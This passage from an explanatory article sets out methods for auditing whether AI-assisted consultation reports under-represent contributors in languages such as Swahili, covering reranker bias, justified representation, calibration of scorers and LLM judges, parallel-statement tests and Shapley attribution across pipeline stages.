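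Some wrong predictions were not passage numbers, so another version of the test let the models choose only among valid numbers. Accuracy was still higher in English than in Swahili, by 34.5 points for Aya23 8B and 8.3 points for Gemma-3 27B. However, Llama-3.3 70B's English accuracy fell from 85.9% to 51.0%. Removing invalid answers should never turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, so something else must have changed too.

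The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and none is among the strongest available today. Organisers should therefore measure the gap for the model they use, with human-translated contributions.

### Sources that never reach the writing model

If there are too many contributions for a model to read at once, software first searches for those relevant to each theme and passes on the best matches. A second program, called a reranker, often puts these matches in order. *All Languages Matter* and a paper on query fusion both found language preferences at this stage, before the model cites anything.

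*All Languages Matter* (2026) reports that rerankers favour documents in English and in the language of the question. With one reranker, about 60% of the documents were in one of these two languages. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) measures how far a document rises in the search results when it is translated into the language of the question, and an auditor could easily do the same. If a Swahili contribution moves from 60th place to 15th after translation, and the software passes on only the top 20, its language has kept it out of the report.

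Counting citations in finished texts is simpler, but the results are harder to interpret. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers to questions about mental health, found that only 11.3% of the citations for Spanish came from countries where Spanish is a national language. The pattern across languages followed the supply of authoritative material, so the low figure does not by itself prove that the models were biased against Spanish sources. A consultation is easier to judge because the auditor knows how many people contributed in each language.

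### Justified representation

A report can cite contributions fairly and still select views unfairly. The standard for selecting them is justified representation, which requires that any large enough group of people who agree on something get at least one item they support.

Suppose 12 participants say which of these statements they support, and the report has room for three:

| Statement | Supporters |
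|---|---|
| A. Automated marking saves teachers time. | 8 English speakers |
| B. Pupils get their results sooner. | The same 8 |
| C. A machine applies the same rules to everyone. | The same 8 |
| D. Somebody must first check that the software doesn't mark down pupils still learning English. | 4 Swahili speakers |

Choosing the three most popular statements gives A, B and C. But with 12 people and three places, four people who agree on a statement are enough to deserve a place. The four Swahili speakers all support D and none of the selected statements, so the selection fails this test. Choosing A, B and D would pass it.

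In general, with n participants and k places, the rule requires that in every group of at least n/k people who all support the same statement, at least one person supports a selected statement. This is a weak requirement. If one of the four Swahili speakers also supported A, the selection of A, B and C would pass even though the other three supported none of those statements.

The threshold also depends on how many quotations the report includes. With 1,000 participants and 20 quotations, a group needs 50 people to have a claim to one. The 40 Swahili speakers who share the worry about pupils learning English would fall short, but they would qualify if the organisers printed 25 quotations.

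The rule applies to views, regardless of who expressed them. If an English speaker had written statement D, quoting that person would satisfy the four Swahili speakers' claim. A report could therefore pass with no Swahili citations.

Balanced justified representation is stricter because it also depends on how many places each group gets. Suppose the same four Swahili speakers also support D2, "Publish the results of that check." A selection of A, D and D2 passes the simpler rule, even though eight people share one place and four people have two. The balanced rule matches each participant with one selected statement, in equal numbers, which here means four people per statement. At least four supporters of A are therefore matched with D or D2, which they don't support. Because they form a large enough group and all support A, the selection fails. With A, B and D, everyone can be matched with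 a statement they support.

### Audits of expert questions and selected opinions

*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) turns justified representation into a score and applies it to 12 sessions run by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants proposed questions for a panel of experts, and a moderator chose which ones to ask. To audit a list of questions, the software finds the largest group whose members would all have been better served by the same unlisted question than by anything on the list. The score is the size of that group divided by n/k. A score below 1 passes, and lower is better.

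| Session | Participants | Questions asked | Moderator | Random choice | Language model, average | Best choice of participants' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US political reform, first session | 57 | 8 | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| AI chatbots (2023), first session | 293 | 11 | 2.23 | 1.27 | 1.05 | 0.26 |
| AI chatbots (2023), second session | 272 | 9 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.27 |
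| AI agents (2024), first session | 164 | 8 | 1.27 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.24 |

In the first session on AI chatbots, n/k is about 27. The moderator's score of 2.23 means that a question nobody asked would have better served a group of about 60 people. The moderators' lists failed in six of the 12 sessions.

De and colleagues also had GPT-4o write 100 lists of new questions for each session. On average, these scored better than the moderator's list in ten sessions and worse in two. The best choice of participants' own questions comes from a program designed to minimise this score, so its low values are expected. A moderator may also have had other good reasons for a choice, such as asking the basic questions first.

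The researchers inferred which questions each participant would support, without a vote, by comparing the embedding of that person's own question with the embeddings of the others. This is a serious weakness for a multilingual audit. The 2023 sessions brought together people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, discussing the issues in their national languages. If an embedder places Portuguese questions close together because they are in Portuguese, the audit may identify a neglected group whose members don't agree on anything. The researchers compared three embedding models and tested one of their assumptions on pairs of questions from Quora, but they give no results by language.

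Votes are better evidence of what people support. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, used data from Remesh, a platform on which people write opinions and vote on those of others. Their six questions about protest had between 105 and 307 participants from the United States. Nobody votes on everything, so Remesh had estimated the missing votes. The researchers compared several ways of selecting opinions:

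- Engagement picks the opinions with the most votes.
- Bridging picks those that do best in the political group that likes them least.
- Diversity spreads the selection across different voting patterns.
- Three methods based on approximations of justified representation use the simple rule, the balanced rule or the balanced rule with a preference for opinions that don't duplicate one another.

For each selection, they calculated the share of participants who supported none of the chosen opinions. They also measured how far the most neglected opinion was from anything selected, counted near-duplicate opinions, and checked whether at least one opinion appealed to every political group.

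No method did best on everything. With only two or three places, the balanced method that avoids duplicates usually left the fewest people without a selected opinion they supported. With more places, the diversity method sometimes did better. Picking the most popular opinions was no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse, because those opinions often had the same supporters. The main results also held in a second dataset from the United Kingdom, where people had voted on every opinion in their group, although the groups had only five members.

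Hafid and colleagues did not compare languages, but their methods would have different effects in a multilingual consultation. Bridging between language groups would select opinions that English and Swahili speakers both like, and leave out a demand that only Swahili speakers make. The methods based on justified representation would protect that demand if enough people supported it, without using data on anyone's language. They would still depend on votes from Swahili speakers who could read the opinions.

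The paper's formal definition of balanced representation for yes-or-no votes is stricter than the usual one described above. Taken literally, it would reject even A, B and D in the example, because the four people matched with B also support A.

### Scores for missing views and a removal test

A group below the threshold has no claim under justified representation, but organisers may still want to know whether its view is missing. Zaghouani proposes three scores for this, each comparing the embeddings of clauses in a draft report with those of the contributions.

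- Coverage takes the best match between any clause and any contribution in each cluster, and combines these values across all clusters. Organisers can weight clusters equally or by size.
- Diversity does the same for minority clusters only. Clusters count for more if they are rare, distinctive or important to participants.
- Erasure measures how poorly the draft reflects important criticisms. For each one, it multiplies the criticism's importance by 1 minus its best match, then adds up the results.

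For example, a criticism with an importance of 0.8 and a best match of 0.5 adds 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 to erasure. If a new draft raises the match to 0.9, the criticism adds only 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08. The system would choose the draft with the best combination of these scores and predicted approval by participants. Facilitators and participants would agree in advance on how much each score can count.

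Zaghouani illustrates this with an invented deliberation on urban transport. Twelve of 200 participants argue for disability access, and their best match is 0.52, below the suggested warning level of 0.7. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not the wheelchair-accessible vehicles the group asked for. One of them challenges the clause and chooses a better version from several the system offers. If the report had ten places, justified representation would protect only groups of 20 or more, so this group would depend on the warning.

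The proposal also includes clause-level provenance, a record of which contributions probably influenced each clause. Similar wording is weak evidence of influence, so the system adds a removal test, which Zaghouani calls knockout regeneration. It removes a contribution from the input, has the model write the clause again and checks how much the text changes.

The test works poorly for common views. If 40 people ask for a teacher's approval, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each would appear not to have mattered. An auditor could instead remove all the Swahili contributions together and compare the new report with the old one. If the reports are nearly identical, the Swahili speakers either said much the same as everybody else or had no influence, and the auditor would have to read their contributions to find out which. The wording of a model's reports also varies between runs,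 so the auditor needs several reports with nothing removed for comparison.

Zaghouani proposes all of this as a framework, without results from an implementation, and the warning level of 0.7 still needs checking against people's judgements. Because embeddings are biased by language, that level may also suit some languages better than others. A high score doesn't prove that the meaning survived, since a clause can closely match a statement and still leave out the statement's condition.

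### Should organisers set language quotas?

A simpler response to a citation gap is to reserve citations for each language. There seems to be no published test of such quotas in consultation reports. In the worked example from the trace record, Swahili speakers made 200 of the 1,000 statements but received only 13 of the 173 citations. A 20% quota, matching their share of the statements, would give them 35.

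The citation rates would then be almost equal, at about 17% of the original statements in each language. But only 91 Swahili statements were still intact when the report was written. The other 109 would remain lost, and the report would still understate support for the views in them. Organisers could also become less likely to look for those losses because the citation figures had improved.

The statements that reach this stage may also be unrepresentative. If clustering has absorbed the Swahili speakers' distinctive worries into larger English themes, the 35 citations will mostly go to people who agree with the English majority. The report would then quote more Swahili speakers without representing more of their concerns. A language quota would also not help English speakers with unusual opinions, and the DeliberationBank study found that summaries represented such opinions less well.

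Quotas can also distort how common a view appears, because readers often judge this from the quotations. Suppose 400 English speakers and ten Swahili speakers support a theme, and each theme gets four quotations, including at least one from each language. Swahili speakers make up 2.4% of the supporters but provide at least a quarter of the quotations. If the Swahili quotation adds a condition, readers may conclude that a quarter of the supporters want it.

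A quota in proportion to each language's share of a theme's supporters avoids most of this distortion, but it doesn't work well for single themes. For the 100 English and 20 Swahili speakers who want a teacher to approve marks, a fair draw of three quotations would include no Swahili speaker 58% of the time. One theme without a Swahili quotation is therefore weak evidence of bias. Across 20 such themes, a fair draw would produce about ten Swahili quotations, and the chance of getting none would be about one in 60,000.

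It makes more sense to set a proportional target for the whole report. The organisers would first decide which views to include and print how many people supported each. They could then choose people to quote at random from those who expressed the view clearly. Readers of each language should judge clarity in the original, because a clumsy translation could exclude someone who spoke clearly. If a consultation has only three speakers of a language, the organisers should also ask before quoting them, because neighbours may recognise the speaker from a quotation labelled with that language.

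## Checking that a gap is real and which stage caused it

Before organisers set a quota or replace any software, they need to know that the gap they measured is real. A person, program or model decides whether each statement survived, and may make more mistakes in one language than in another. Those mistakes look like losses in the pipeline.

### The scorer in the European Parliament study

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* found that speakers of smaller languages got lower scores even when the models summarised official English translations. The scoring software may have caused part of this gap, because it compared English with English for English speakers but Finnish with English for Finnish speakers, even if the model had read the English translation.

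The researchers acknowledge the limits of multilingual embedding models, but they also conclude from their validation that score differences come from the summarising method, not the evaluation. That conclusion is too strong for differences between languages, because they varied the model that reconstructs the speeches but not the one that scores them.

The scorer's embeddings come from the software library in which Reimers and Gurevych published their multilingual models, so their tests give a rough idea of the possible error. On agreement with human rankings of sentence similarity, their best model scored 88.8 out of 100 for pairs of English sentences and between 80.9 (English and Turkish) and 86.3 (English and Italian) for mixed-language pairs. The model found a sentence's translation among up to 1,000 candidates 96.4% of the time for Finnish and 95.8% for Estonian. A scorer of this type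 is therefore unlikely to fail completely at recognising Finnish or Estonian speeches.

The model did far worse on languages without matched sentences in its training data, scoring 18.6% for Irish and 27.6% for Swahili. Another version, trained on 173,000 English-Swahili sentence pairs, reached about 86% for Swahili. Maltese, an official EU language, was not among the 50 languages with matched training data.

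A high matching rate does not rule out a penalty. If a Finnish sentence has a similarity of 0.75 with its English translation and 0.40 with every other candidate, the software will pick the translation every time, yet an English paraphrase of an English sentence might score 0.85. The best evidence against such a penalty is the pooled test described earlier, in which mixing ten language combinations hardly affected the ranking. That test did not include Finnish, Estonian or any other smaller EU language. It also used embeddings of whole sentences, whereas BERTScore compares single words. An English speaker's exact words can reappear in an English summary.

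The scorer probably explains little of any penalty for German or French speakers, but it could explain a good part of the penalty for the smallest languages. The researchers could check this with data they already have, because every speech has an official English translation. Scoring the reconstructions against those translations would compare English with English for every speaker. If the penalty disappeared for summaries made from the translations, the summarising step would not be the cause.

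### Model judges and entailment checkers

Many researchers now ask a language model to judge whether an output is correct. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five such judges on parallel material in 25 languages. They submitted only reference answers, so a reliable judge should have accepted all of them. On summaries, the judges accepted between 56% (GPT-3.5) and 90% (Aya-Expanse, a model built for multilingual use).

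Fu and Liu measured consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The average was about 0.3, and low-resource languages did particularly badly. However, kappa can be low even when verdicts nearly always match. GPT-3.5 had a kappa of 0.14 on answers to reading questions, but it accepted 97.7% of them. At that rate, two language versions would get the same verdict about 95.5% of the time by chance, and the observed kappa raises this only to about 96%. On summaries, GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, and an acceptance rate of 65.6%, which together imply the same verdict for only about 79% of pairs. Kappa also does not show how often the judge rejects intact statements in each language, which an auditor needs to know.

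LLM judges can also give scores that are too high. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) cites research on GPT-4 in nine languages. Where human opinions differed, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores, especially in lower-resource languages and those not written in the Latin alphabet. An embedding score may therefore exaggerate a gap for Swahili speakers, while an LLM judge that scores too high may hide it.

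The same survey covers 33 papers that used model judges for low-resource or multilingual work. Fifteen relied on a single family of models. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but some of these did so only in English, where the check is least needed. One of the other ten used a judge in 18 languages, including Swahili, and treated its preferences as correct without testing them.

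The instructions also matter. Fu and Liu examined them with only one judge, GPT-4o. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) varies both the judge and the instructions and, as its title indicates, the effect of the instructions depends on the judge, so an auditor who changes either has to repeat the checks.

There is less evidence on entailment checkers, the models that estimate whether one text implies another. Ki and colleagues used a multilingual checker to select their test sentences, but applied it only to English text. People largely agreed with its judgments, but that doesn't show how well the checker works in Swahili. Suppose a checker recognises 95% of true matches in English and 80% in Swahili. A report that covered both languages equally well would then appear to have a relative retention of 0.84.

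### A baseline for each language

An auditor can measure a scorer's errors by giving it cases with known answers. A bilingual person writes a faithful short English version of some statements in each language. Their average score is the ceiling for that language. Pairing each original with an English version of a different statement on the same topic gives the floor. The English statements need faithful paraphrases, because exact copies would set the ceiling too high, and all the short versions should be about as long as the pipeline's own output. The scores can then be put on a common scale:

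Calibrated score = (observed score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

These invented figures show what can happen to a gap:

| | English | Finnish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Floor | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Observed score | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Calibrated score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Before calibration, the Finnish score is 78% of the English score and the Swahili score is 38%. After calibration, the Finnish gap disappears, but the Swahili score is still only 60% of the English one. Calibration also magnifies errors in the Swahili scores nearly twice as much as errors in the English scores, because the Swahili range from floor to ceiling is only 0.40.

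The formula also works for judges that answer yes or no. The ceiling is the share of intact statements the judge accepts, and the floor is the share of damaged statements it accepts, such as those with the condition removed. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of intact statements in both languages, but 10% of damaged ones in English and 40% in Swahili. If it accepts 78% of the pipeline's English output and 73% of its Swahili output, the corrected shares are 80% for English and 60% for Swahili, so the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 20.

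Zaghouani recommends having human raters rather than model judges give the final verdicts, and reporting how well the raters agree, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.7 (another scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The survey of model judges adds that researchers should document how well the raters know the language, since even a fluent reader may not know the dialect.

Different pairs of human judges usually rate the Swahili and English statements, and one pair may be stricter than the other. If the Swahili judges also rate a sample of the English statements, the auditor can compare the two pairs on the same material.

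Ideally, the auditor runs at least two automatic scorers of different types alongside the human sample. If all of them show a gap of similar size after calibration, the gap is probably real. If an embedding score shows a gap but the human judges find none, the auditor should trust the judges and drop the score for that language.

### Groups that differ in more than language

A real gap may still have a cause other than language, such as statement length. Suppose extraction keeps 90% of long statements and 70% of short ones in every language. If 20% of the English statements and 60% of the Swahili ones are short, it will keep 86% of the English statements and 78% of the Swahili ones.

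Swahili speakers are worse off either way, but the fix depends on the cause. Here, changing how the software handles short statements would help them, while a better translation model would not.

The usual remedy is to compare statements within similar groups or to use a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. In the European Parliament study, the regression for language included speaking order, the summarising method and whether the model had worked from a translation. A separate regression covered party, and neither included the length or topic of a speech. If speakers of smaller languages gave shorter speeches, or belonged more often to parties that the summaries represented less well, those differences may account for some of the language penalty.

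The auditor must take each statement's length and topic from the original recording or text. A Swahili statement may be short in the software's transcript because the software missed half of it, and comparing it with short English statements would then hide the loss. The pipeline's clusters are also an unreliable measure of topic if clustering is a suspected cause of the gap.

Speaking order is easier to deal with than opinion or topic, which an auditor can't shuffle. Shuffling the written contributions breaks any link between their language and their place in the order.

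### Parallel statements

Running the same content through the pipeline in two languages removes these differences. For the consultation on AI in schools, an auditor could take 50 English and 50 Swahili statements and have people translate each into the other language. Using only statements originally written in English would test only what English speakers say.

Each statement should appear among the real contributions in only one language per run, because including both versions would give its point an extra supporter. In the first run, half of the 100 statements are in English and half in Swahili, and the second run swaps the languages. For spoken input, one bilingual person can record both versions so that the voice and microphone stay the same.

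The invented results below show how many statements were still intact after clustering:

| | Swahili version intact | Swahili version lost |
|---|---|---|
| English version intact | 55 | 24 |
| English version lost | 6 | 15 |

The English versions survived 79 times and the Swahili versions 61 times, a relative retention of 0.77. Only the 30 statements whose two versions had different outcomes help the auditor judge whether language mattered. Of these, 24 survived only in English and 6 only in Swahili. If language made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than twice in 1,000 tests.

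In the worked example, 45.5% of the real Swahili statements and 80% of the real English ones were retained up to the same point, a relative retention of 0.57. If the parallel test captures the effect of language correctly, language accounts for somewhat less than half of this gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest would come from differences in what people said and how they said it.

Testing with translated items could make the measured gap too small, because these items are easier in some ways than real contributions. A translator writes complete sentences, while residents break off, repeat themselves and switch languages. Translations also often stay close to the original wording, which can bring the embeddings of the two versions closer together than those of two independent statements. And statements first written in English rarely mention the local office or school custom that a Swahili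 speaker would complain about.

Bad translations have the opposite effect. Ki and colleagues estimated the quality of their machine translations with COMETKiwi, but its scores are not comparable between languages. In an audit, bilingual readers should therefore check every item before the test.

### Swapping one stage

Parallel statements can show that language matters, but an error at one stage may cause a loss at a later one. A stage swap can reveal this. In the worked example, 170 of the 200 Swahili statements survived transcription, and the report cited 13. Suppose people transcribe the Swahili recordings and 196 statements survive, which matches the English rate of 98%. If the later stages lost the same shares as before, the report would cite

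196 × 13 / 170 ≈ 15

The auditor then reruns the later stages with the new, accurate transcripts. If the report now cites 20 Swahili statements, five more than the formula predicts, some of the old transcripts that were counted as intact must have caused losses in later stages.

Transcription accounted for 13% of the logarithmic gap in the trace record, but the rerun closes 38% of it (ln(20/13) = 0.43 of a total of 1.124) if the English citation rate stays the same. An organiser who relied on the trace record alone might have kept the transcription software.

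The English rate may change. If the report always has 173 citations, giving seven more to Swahili speakers takes seven away from English speakers. Relative retention would then rise from 0.325 to 0.52, partly because the English rate fell. The auditor should report both rates.

A rerun can also give a different result because the models' output varies. Suppose the number of Swahili citations has a standard deviation of 2.5 between runs. With a single run of each version, the second result would be at least five away from the predicted 15 about one time in five by chance. With ten runs of each, chance would be very unlikely to produce a difference of five between the averages.

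*llmSHAP* (2025), a study of methods for explaining language models' output, recommends averaging repeated runs for the same reason. It also describes a method that needs fewer runs, in which the researcher saves one output for each combination and reuses it. This makes the results consistent with one another, but they depend on a single sampled output per combination. Repeated runs do not remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 200 Swahili statements, so the audit still needs the intervals described earlier.

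### Dividing the blame between stages

Swapping several stages raises another problem. Suppose replacing clustering alone, with people sorting the statements, raises Swahili citations from 13 to 18, because the sorters can sometimes guess what a garbled transcript meant. Replacing both transcription and clustering gives 22. The gain from each stage then depends on which one the auditor replaces first:

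| | Gain from transcription | Gain from clustering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription first | 7 (13 to 20) | 2 (20 to 22) | 9 |
| Clustering first | 4 (18 to 22) | 5 (13 to 18) | 9 |
| Average | 5.5 | 3.5 | 9 |

When stages are repaired one at a time, a loss that either repair could have prevented is attributed to the stage repaired first. But if transcription garbles half of a statement and translation drops the other half, repairing only one may recover nothing, and the whole loss is then attributed to the stage repaired last.

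The bottom row of the table gives the Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. For each possible order, the auditor notes how much a stage adds at the moment of its replacement, and then averages over all orders. With n stages, this is

Share of stage i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of stages the auditor has already replaced, |S| is the number of stages in S, and v(S) is the result with those stages replaced. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the stages in S come before i. *Compositional RL* (2026), which applies the method to groups of language models, explains that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes the result gets nothing, and each member's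 shares add up when two results are combined.

These values are best computed from the logarithm of relative retention. Then, if no stage affects another's losses, the order in which stages are repaired doesn't change the result, and each stage's share equals its share in the trace record. With raw citation counts, the order matters even when the stages don't interact, because repairing a stage adds more citations once later stages lose fewer statements.

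Researchers have used the method on similar software. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) measures how much each module contributes to the performance of systems built on language models. One combination of three modules succeeded 78.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the baseline and 21.2% for a different combination of two. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components and concluded that adding the best one at each step is unreliable. Interference between components reversed between a small and a large model, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the shares still hold after an organiser changes models. Neither study concerns public consultations.

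If each of the five stages can be done by software or by people, there are 32 combinations. Software can manage that many, but the human work would be heavy. Human translators would have to translate both the software's transcripts and the human ones, people doing the third stage would face four different inputs, and so on, for a total of 31 rounds of human work. Grouping the stages into three blocks (transcription with translation, extraction with clustering, and citation) reduces this to eight combinations and seven rounds. The auditor would save one output from each machine stage for people to work from, and accept that the result depends partly on which output was saved.

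The averages help divide responsibility, for instance between two suppliers. An organiser who can afford only one repair needs a simpler figure, the gain from replacing each stage alone in the current pipeline. In the example, replacing transcription gains seven citations and replacing clustering gains five, and the organiser can weigh each gain against its cost. Both the averages and the single-stage gains also depend on what replaces the stage. For example, transcription software will look worse when compared with a transcriber who knows the local dialect than with one who does not.

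### What an audit should publish

A reader who wasn't involved should be able to recalculate the main results and see which languages the audit could not assess. Zaghouani's list for research on deliberation includes anonymised logs, rating instructions, human-labelled examples and the analysis code, with hypotheses and measures registered in advance. For an audit of language gaps, the minimum would be:

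- The number of participants and statements in each language, and how many statements entered and survived each stage, with intervals for the rates and ratios.
- The rules for dividing contributions into statements and for counting one as intact, written before the results were known.
- The judges' languages and dialects, how often they agreed, and how the judges for different languages rated the same sample.
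- The name and version of every model and scorer, with its instructions and settings, and each scorer's ceiling and floor in every language.
- The results for parallel statements, including who translated them and in which direction.
- Every stage swap, including those that made no difference, with the number of runs and how much they varied.

To protect participants' privacy, the auditor can publish only totals and let an independent reviewer inspect the full trace records. If a language had only three participants, even the totals may reveal too much. The auditor should then report that people took part in that language but that the audit could not measure how the pipeline treated them, so that readers don't mistake the missing row for a finding of no loss.
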